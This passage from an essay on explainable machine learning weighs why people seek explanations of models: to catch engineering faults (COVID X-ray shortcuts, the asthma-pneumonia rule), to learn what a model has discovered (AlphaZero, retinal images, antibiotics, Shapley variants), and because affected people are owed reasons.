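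Both sides can also cite the remedy as support. Janizek told Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had made little difference, while better data had made a large one. This seems to support better engineering, but the engineers would still have to know what was wrong with their existing data. In a 2021 account by the Allen School, the team's computer science department, he also warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. The same account reports DeGrave's view that hospitals rarely or never used these models to treat patients, so the shortcuts probably did little harm.

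### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault that testing on another hospital's data would probably not have exposed. The fault dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models, neural networks, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

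The project was also trying out a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the hospital records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general.

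Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care and 50 die, but that 200 would have died without it. A model trained on the records gives such patients a 5% risk. Its developers test it on the records of another 1,000, of whom again about 50 die, so the prediction looks perfect. Suppose also that 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The hospital now uses the model to decide whom to send home, and since 5% is well below average, it sends home the patients with asthma. Then 200 of them die instead of 50. The model has made 150 extra deaths likely without a single error that its test could have detected, because the test measured

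P(death | asthma, the usual care)

and the hospital needed to know

P(death | asthma, sent home).

A second hospital whose doctors also rush asthma patients to intensive care would have produced the same reassuring result.

The project's members assumed that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had too. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

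Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used an interpretable model called a GA²M, which calculates risk as a sum:

log odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one of the 46 inputs, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of them, such as age and cancer. The model had 56 of these terms, so a doctor could look through all of them and redraw any that seemed wrong. The asthma pattern was there again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect people, probably for the same reason. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone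 had recorded all of those as zero, meaning normal.

Readers of a model like this still need to know some medicine, and they judge its patterns by whether they make sense. London distrusts that kind of judgement because surgeons once thought radical mastectomy made sense. Here, though, the surprise only prompted the team to find out how hospitals treated asthma patients, and the answer settled the matter. A mistaken pattern that looked plausible would not have prompted a check. The researchers couldn't decide about some other patterns. For example, a small jump in risk at 67 might reflect retirement or might be noise.

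### A wrong question put to the data

Defenders of the distrust account have a good reply to the pneumonia case, which is that the model predicted what it was trained to predict. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, largely agrees. He calls the original model correct for actuarial use, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, whereas only someone choosing the care needs a different number. AAAS's conference summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

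According to this reply, better engineers would have begun by asking what happens to patients who go home. They would have noticed that the records held few patients with asthma who went home, and would have known, without looking inside the model, not to trust its predictions for them. If they had missed this, a clinical trial would have shown that patients did worse when the model decided who went home.

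The trial is the less attractive option. The project was planning one, and its members rejected the neural networks because they didn't want to put the trial's participants at risk. On the invented numbers, a trial that sent home 100 patients with asthma would have caused about 15 deaths. Researchers also couldn't have gathered better records first because, as Caruana (2017) points out in an earlier set of slides, withholding care from asthma patients to see what happens would be unethical.

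Causal analysis would have been safer, and this is the better reply. An analyst can work out in advance that any condition that brings a patient extra treatment may look harmless in the records, but she still has to know which conditions those are. Asthma is easy to identify, but nobody had thought of chest pain until the readable model showed that it lowered the predicted risk. So the case doesn't prove that only an explanation could have found the fault. The explanation did find it with little effort and before anyone was hurt, and it revealed two more suspect conditions that a careful analyst might have missed.

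### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Researchers found the asthma rule because one of the project's models was readable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks that all models for high-stakes decisions should be readable, and that adding post-hoc explanations to opaque models makes matters worse.

Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. It can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses a released prisoner's age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in American data, to predict whether he will be arrested again. An explanation based on race might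 predict the model's outputs quite well, although the model never uses race. An engineer who relies on such explanations has to debug the explanation model as well as the original.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, like age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

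Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

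and otherwise predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS produced the list by searching for the one that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, for example, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rule list and COMPAS had similar false positive and false negative rates. The list is also less prone to data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

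This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against complex models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. A short list that matches it may or may not match the best opaque model that someone could train on the same data.

Caruana's team made that kind of comparison on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset about patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees are opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The figures are AUCs:

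| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M performed best on one dataset and practically tied on the other, as Rudin would expect. But in the 1990s, before GA²Ms existed, researchers on the pneumonia project had to choose between neural networks and methods like logistic regression. They chose a model they could read, even though its AUC was 0.09 lower on one dataset. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy seems to depend on which interpretable methods exist at the time and who knows how to use them. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build.

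The word "interpretable" is also questionable for the GA²M in the second column, which has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can see which terms mattered most for a single patient, but she couldn't follow the whole calculation, so the model would fail Lipton's strict test. Searching for an unknown fault in it would take a very long time.

Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin proposes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. This is more informative than a heat map, since the comparison is part of the real calculation. But it doesn't show whether two throats match in colour, shape or texture. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps, which show what parts of an image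 a network uses but not how it uses them.

She also gives a theoretical reason for optimism. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model. She makes two policy proposals. The stricter would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones do on the same task. Even London could accept the milder proposal, because a hospital would then know how many extra errors, if any, it would be accepting by choosing an interpretable model.

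### Can post-hoc explanations find a planted fault?

Engineers who already have an opaque model, or who can't build a good interpretable one, must rely on post-hoc methods. The horse and X-ray studies suggest that these methods can find real faults, but controlled tests have been less encouraging.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and several co-authors tested heat maps like the ones above, which are also called saliency maps. They scrambled the internal numbers of trained networks, destroying whatever the networks had learned, and checked whether the heat maps changed. With some methods, including guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed. These methods were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the picture. A heat map that stays the same when the model is ruined can't reveal what is wrong with the model.

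There is also a mathematical worry about SHAP, a popular kind of feature attribution. Jessica, a contributor to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reported it from a 2023 talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike Luxburg. Researchers can prove that SHAP correctly recovers the effects in a model that simply adds up separate effects, but people could read such a model without SHAP. In a deep network, the effect of one input may depend on many others, so giving each input a single share averages over an enormous number of combinations. An explanation that listed them all would be too long to read.

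Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested fault-finding directly by planting the faults themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To all the training images in one category they added a false clue, which was either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. Then they tried three types of explanation:

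- heat maps, by four different methods
- a concept method called TCAV, in which the user names a concept, such as "tag", and the method estimates how much the model depends on it
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heat maps picked it out. The faulty hand model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily have concluded that it was faulty too. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms. On images without the tag, none of the methods gave a conclusive sign that anything was wrong. The blur was hard to detect with heat maps or TCAV, even for people who knew about it.

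The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. People who saw explanations but had no warning about false clues gave it a median of 3, whichever type they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group went as low as 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations don't help people who don't already know what to look for. Their figures are slightly kinder than that, since a drop from 4 to 3 is a real effect, but a 3 wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. (And the people who saw the ranking of training images, without a warning, also gave a *sound* model a 3.)

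*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown false clue, and according to its subtitle, some may.

This helps explain why the earlier studies succeeded. The horse tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked at enough heat maps was bound to come across it. DeGrave's team suspected shortcuts from the start and had a failed external test to explain. Both teams were experts, and both treated a heat map as a hint they had to check. An engineer at the hospital who suspects that his model relies on a tag can do the same by looking at heat maps for many tagged images, then cutting the tag out and running the model again.

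## The view that explanations show what a model has discovered

On the discovery account, people ask for explanations because a model that predicts well may be using some regularity in the world that nobody has noticed, and they want to learn it. A medical researcher who finds a surprising pattern in a model hopes that it is true, unlike an engineer who wants to get rid of his model's reliance on a hospital tag.

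Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe what people know and what machines know as two overlapping sets, H and M. They complain that most interpretability research tries to fit a model's workings into the overlap, the ideas people already have. They want to find the part of M that lies outside H. Their standard example is move 37 in the second game of a match between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

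The discovery and distrust accounts predict opposite responses to evidence that a model is reliable. If people ask for explanations because they doubt the engineering, they should lose interest as this evidence builds up. If they hope to learn from the model, they should become more interested, because a model that predicts better is more likely to be using something real. Chess players similarly study the games of programs that play well.

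But a model can beat every expert without containing anything for them to learn. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. If a chess program wins only because it examines a vast number of positions, a player can understand exactly how it works and still play no better.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

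In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. It predicted a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average, and the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. The result for sex was the surprising one, because eye doctors had no way of telling a man's retina from a woman's.

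This is an unusually clear counterexample to the distrust account. People who wondered how the network did it wanted to know what differed between male and female eyes. They can't have been looking for assurance before relying on the network, because no hospital needs a camera and a neural network to find out whether a patient is male or female.

The heat maps explained little, highlighting the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. Rudin's complaint about heat maps applies here, since a doctor who knows only that the optic disc matters doesn't know whether to examine its size, colour or shape.

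Korot and colleagues (2021) confirmed with a separate network that sex can be predicted from retinal photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from the same collection as the training data, and 78.6% accuracy on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In the hospital photographs, the network was right about 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision. This suggests that part of the signal is in the fovea, although diseased eyes may just be harder to photograph. So ordinary testing can sometimes produce hypotheses about the world without anyone looking inside the network, if the tester breaks down the results in a useful way.

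### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues went beyond heat maps and tried to teach people what a model had learned. They chose chess because people have recorded their knowledge of it for centuries and skill at it is easy to measure. Their model was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many concepts familiar to human players in its neural network, although the program had not been trained on human games. Schut's team looked for concepts that players did not already know.

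AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position and suggests moves, with a search program, which plays out many possible continuations and picks the most promising. Each position produces thousands of numbers inside the network, including 16,384 in the layer where the team did most of its work. The team represented a concept as a list of weights, v, for these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position whose internal numbers are z.

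To find new concepts, they began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several that it considered and rejected. Then they searched for a v with few non-zero weights such that

v·z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v·z(rejected line, move t), for every move t.

If White gains space at every step of the chosen line but not in the rejected ones, a v that measures White's space would satisfy the condition. The team reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. Nobody had to name a concept in advance, which matters because people can only name concepts they already have.

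A set of weights that separates two lines of play may not affect how the program plays. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested for an effect in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, using puzzles with known strategic themes. When they pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction of v, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on that theme. So the method can find directions that the network uses, at least for concepts that people already understand.

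Most of the candidates for new concepts were useless or familiar. To test whether a concept was useful, the team took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come only from having a strong teacher. The usefulness test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

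The team then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its v more accurately from the network's responses to positions in AlphaZero's games than from its responses to positions in human games. Another 27.1% failed, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. A concept that passes this test fits AlphaZero's games better than recorded human games, which is some evidence that it is new to people. Schut and colleagues admit that establishing more is hard, since any description of a new idea in words will sound like a combination of old ones.

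Four elite grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
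| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, their score rose from 25% to 47%.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed the bishop to the square e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn on h6 weakens the defences of Black's king. In one continuation, White can exploit this by giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The sacrifice leaves White better off, but it would lose if the pawn were not on h6. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but this grandmaster missed the plan, and solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the second four.

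The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is weaker than the table suggests. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Whole-number changes with that average and those counts must have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, so it probably isn't due to chance.

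It is harder to say what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The experiment with the student network compared training on a concept with training on random positions, but the experiment with people had no such comparison. The grandmasters may simply have realised that AlphaZero likes strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players who always look for unobvious ideas. One participant, Vladimir Kramnik, had also co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's concepts, so he already knew the program's style. The team calls the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

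The word "explanation" also fits the grandmaster study only loosely. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and even the researchers could describe them only roughly. The researchers used the model's internals to choose examples, and relied on the four grandmasters to work out what the examples had in common. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, also argues for learning from language models, but few subjects have both a superhuman model and students this skilled.

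### Antibiotics and a blood test

A chess researcher can check a new idea by playing it out, but biologists have to test theirs in the laboratory. For *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results to make predictions for about 12 million other compounds.

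Besides finding the compounds with the best predictions, Wong and colleagues wanted to know which part of each molecule was responsible for its predicted activity, because chemists who know that can design related drugs. They used a search procedure to look for a smaller piece of the molecule that the networks would still predict to be active by itself. They called this piece a rationale, and grouped compounds that shared one into possible new classes of antibiotic.

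The team then tested 283 compounds. Those that worked against the bacteria were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales. One class also worked against strains that resist existing antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice. The tests supported a prediction about chemistry, based on the explanation, that could easily have been wrong. Heat maps of the retina were never tested in this way. However, the mouse results would be equally good evidence for the drug if the team had chosen it at random.

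In a more recent case, the company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on the human epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Pleiades can detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in the fragments of DNA in a person's blood. The interpretability company Goodfire examined the model and concluded that it relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments.

According to Goodfire's customer story, Prima Mente's model already detected early Alzheimer's as well as any other method, but it could have been using a huge number of signals. Prima Mente asked for an explanation because it had to narrow these down to validate particular biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and move towards approval by the American drug regulator. The company wanted both a discovery and something to show the people who would have to be convinced. The same work served both motives,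 though they are easy to separate in theory.

Goodfire tested its conclusion by training a simple model on the fragment lengths alone. The model reached an AUC of 0.78 in what Goodfire describes as a pilot study. This is a sensible check, since the model should have failed if the lengths carried no information. But the model is far from accurate enough for diagnosis, since it would rank a person without Alzheimer's above one with it 22% of the time.

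The finding is biologically plausible. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, the fragments reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die. But handling can also affect fragment length. If a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If a clinic left its Alzheimer's patients' samples standing longer than the others, fragment lengths could differ for reasons unrelated to the brain, and the difference would be a shortcut like those in the chest X-rays.

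Data from elsewhere would help to rule this out. Goodfire says on its *Life Sciences* page that the simple classifier also works on an independent cohort, and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that people then adapt to particular tasks). But Goodfire sells interpretability, and the confirmation would be much stronger if a laboratory with no stake in Pleiades measured fragment lengths in its own patients and found the same pattern. The laboratory wouldn't need access to the model, because the hypothesis is no longer about the model.

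### Two ways to share the credit

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. The clearest demonstration uses *Shapley values*, the basis of SHAP.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let the players join the team one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the winnings rise when she joins. This amount may depend on who joined before her, so take the average over every possible order. For M players, the share of player i is

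φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all M! orders. In each order, S is the set of players who joined before i, and v(S) is what those players can win by themselves.

In feature attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the prize. It isn't obvious what v(S) should be, because a model can't run with half its inputs missing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways to fill the gap:

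- The *interventional* version fixes the inputs in S at their actual values, lets the others vary as they usually do, and averages the output. It ignores any connection between the two groups.
- The *observational* version averages the output over cases in which the inputs in S really have those values. The other inputs therefore take whatever values normally go with them.

Suppose that a hospital model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is a patient's temperature according to a bedside sensor, in degrees above or below the average. The second, x₂, is the copy of that number in the patient's notes, so x₂ always equals x₁ and both have a mean of 0. The model reads only the sensor:

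f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

A patient's temperature is one degree above average, so the input is (1, 1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0, which leaves 1 unit of credit to share. The table gives v(S) for each set of known inputs:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor only | 1 | 1 |
| Notes only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the notes are known and the sensor reading isn't. In the interventional version, writing "1" in the notes doesn't affect the sensor, so its average reading is still 0. In the observational version, a patient with a 1 in the notes must also have a sensor reading of 1.

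There are two orders to average. If the sensor joins first, it gets all the credit in both versions. If the notes join first, they get nothing in the interventional version, because the output stays at 0 until the sensor joins. In the observational version they get everything, because they already reveal what the sensor says. The averages are therefore

- interventional: (1, 0)
- observational: (½, ½).

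An auditor of the model needs (1, 0), because a broken sensor will make the model go wrong and a mistake in the notes will not affect it. For her, (½, ½) is false because it gives half the credit to an input the model never uses.

Someone studying the patients would find (½, ½) more useful. In the data, the notes predict the output exactly as well as the sensor does, and this model uses one rather than the other by accident. If he saw (1, 0), he might conclude that the notes contain no information about fever. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data".

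Critics object that the interventional version depends on how the model behaves for impossible patients, such as one whose notes say 1 when the sensor says 0, and that the observational version can give credit to something that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues show the second problem with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the observational version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs. This could help someone who suspects that a lender's model uses other inputs as proxies for race, but it would mislead someone looking for an input to change.

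They also tried both versions on two realistic problems. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on their loans. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs by one version or the other, then set the highest-ranked inputs to their averages one by one. The model's predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That is almost guaranteed, since they were measuring the model's reaction and only the interventional version describes it. (Nor can a real applicant set her age to the average.)

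The second problem used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a group of similar ones. The observational version recovered more of the 40 true genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had not used. But the interventional version also did better when the researchers used a model that spreads its weights over similar genes. Choosing a suitable model may therefore help a biologist as much as choosing a suitable explanation.

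The biologist can't learn what causes what even from the observational answer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, in which v(S) accounts for how fixing one input would affect the others. In the hospital example, changing the notes doesn't change the sensor, so the causal answer is (1, 0). If the second input were instead an infection that raised the first, the same formula applied to the same data would give (½, ½). Nobody can choose between these answers without knowing how the inputs affect each other, which may be what a researcher hoped to learn. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and observational versions as controversial.

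### From the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people worry too much about a model's opacity. She thinks understanding is limited instead by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer with one said to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque, but doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the skin network can add to their understanding. There was no comparable evidence about faces, and that network might have been responding to grooming or to how people choose to photograph themselves.

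On this view, a perfect explanation of the face network would not help much by itself. It would identify which features of the photographs the network used, but someone would still have to find out why those features were associated with sexual orientation. The same is true of the retinal network. Sullivan may underestimate the problem of opacity, though, because researchers often can't look for evidence of a link until they know what the link is. The Alzheimer's researchers could investigate fragment length only after someone had identified it.

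Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, offers a way to judge which patterns to take seriously. He distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how it captures *real patterns*, regularities that exist in the world whether or not a particular model uses them. He then applies an old idea from the philosophy of science, that a result is more likely to be real if several independent methods produce it. If three such methods each had a 20% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

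Explanations often fail this test. Hancox-Li discusses work by Dong and Rudin in which many models predicted new offences by released prisoners about equally well. The models that gave less importance to criminal history gave more to race. A researcher who looked at only one model could have reached almost any conclusion about which factor mattered. Rudin welcomes having so many good models to choose from, but someone who wants to learn about crime needs to look at all of them.

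The 0.8% figure assumes independence. Three kinds of model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, but all of them had been trained on records that reflected the same hospital practice. A researcher who took their agreement as evidence that asthma protects people would have been badly wrong, and training ten more models on such records wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

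Methods of explanation can also agree with each other and be wrong. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore set two requirements. First, each method on its own should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Only then should methods with the same purpose be compared, and they should give the same explanation of the same case. The heat maps that hardly changed when Adebayo's team scrambled the network fail the first requirement because they don't explain different cases differently, although several methods with this flaw might still agree perfectly.

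Under the condition about purpose, the Shapley answers (1, 0) and (½, ½) can disagree without either being at fault, because they answer different questions. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and their work is purely conceptual, so it remains unknown how often explanations that meet both requirements are right. Their requirements also mostly concern whether an explanation fits the model, so the asthma pattern could meet them.

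### Finding out without an explanation

Eamon Duede, another philosopher, argues that scientists can make discoveries with opaque models without solving any of these problems. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), he relies on the distinction between how people come up with a hypothesis and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and doesn't have to explain the dream if experiments support the idea. Similarly, scientists can get a hypothesis from an opaque model and then test it by ordinary methods that don't depend on the model.

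The antibiotic halicin is a good example. In 2020, Stokes and colleagues reported in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* that a neural network had picked it out from a library of existing compounds. Tests on bacteria and in mice showed that it worked, and the researchers didn't need to know why the network had selected it. London thinks medicine should treat aspirin and lithium the same way, so Duede's argument gives some support to the distrust account. If researchers can make discoveries by testing a black box's outputs, the wish to discover things is a weaker reason to open it.

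But this works only if the model's output is itself something to test. Halicin is a molecule, so a chemist can test it in a dish. When the retinal network outputs "female", a researcher can test only whether the patient is a woman, and wouldn't learn from a thousand correct answers what distinguishes women's retinas from men's. AlphaZero's moves are somewhere in between, because a player can test a move by playing it but has to work out the idea behind it before using that idea in a different position.

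One of Duede's own examples also used an explanation. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from many others, and feature attribution indicated that three of those others contributed most to its predictions. This led them to a conjecture, which was false as first stated, and then to a theorem. As Duede would expect, the proof doesn't mention the network, but the mathematicians might never have known what to prove from the network's predictions alone.

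A defender of the distrust account could reasonably reply that it only concerns people deciding whether to rely on a system, not scientists looking for new ideas. But that means giving up the claim that better engineering would remove the need for explanations in general. If engineers proved that the retinal network never made a mistake, eye doctors would have more reason to ask how it worked.

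## The view that explanations are owed to the people a decision affects

On the entitlement account, a bank that turns someone down for a loan, or a board that refuses a prisoner parole, owes that person reasons for the decision because it has power over their life. With reasons, a borrower can contest the decision, change what she does before she applies again, and judge whether the bank may fairly apply its rule to her. By contrast, nobody wrongs an eye doctor if she never finds out how the retinal network works.

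Defenders of the account say that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them even if the system is never wrong. Suppose a bank's model refuses only people who would fail to repay. A refused applicant would have no grounds to dispute its prediction, but she might still want to know whether paying off a credit card would help, and she might object to a rule that held her neighbours' debts against her, however well it predicted. Neither more engineering nor a scientific finding about why people in general default would answer her question or her objection.

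Real lending models estimate risks, which makes her complaint stronger. If a bank turns down 100 people with a 20% risk of default, and the estimates are exactly right, 80 of them would have repaid their loans. An engineer could still find nothing wrong with the model.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The right to explanation* with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and later execute him without ever telling him the charge. He can't contest the verdict, and he couldn't have avoided it by obeying the rules, because he doesn't know them. Vredenburgh thinks some teachers in Washington, D.C., were in a broadly similar position. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that scored teachers' performance, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain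 why they had lost their jobs.

She takes her idea of a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that rights limit what powerful people and institutions may do. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable.

The interest is *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to speak up for themselves and to find their way through a system of rules. It includes having some say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. She thinks this interest is important enough to justify a right to an explanation only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include courts, welfare offices and many employers and lenders, but not websites that recommend films.

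Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rule, the main reasons for having it, and what people generally have to do to satisfy it, but not the whole calculation. Her best example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had processed their case.

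The cost is harder to deal with. A detailed explanation is useless to most people, a simple one may leave out what matters, and writing a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits. When Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, refusal notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Before the automation, people could have phoned a caseworker and learned which signature was missing. Like Norvig's auditor, such an expert could also notice unfairness across many cases.

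Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to part of this solution. Vredenburgh would let an institution keep a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that are only approximately true, so some people might spend years trying to satisfy a rule that doesn't apply to them. She partly accepts this objection. When a decision seriously harms people or takes away something they are entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gave them no chance to learn how to comply.

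### Explanation and justification

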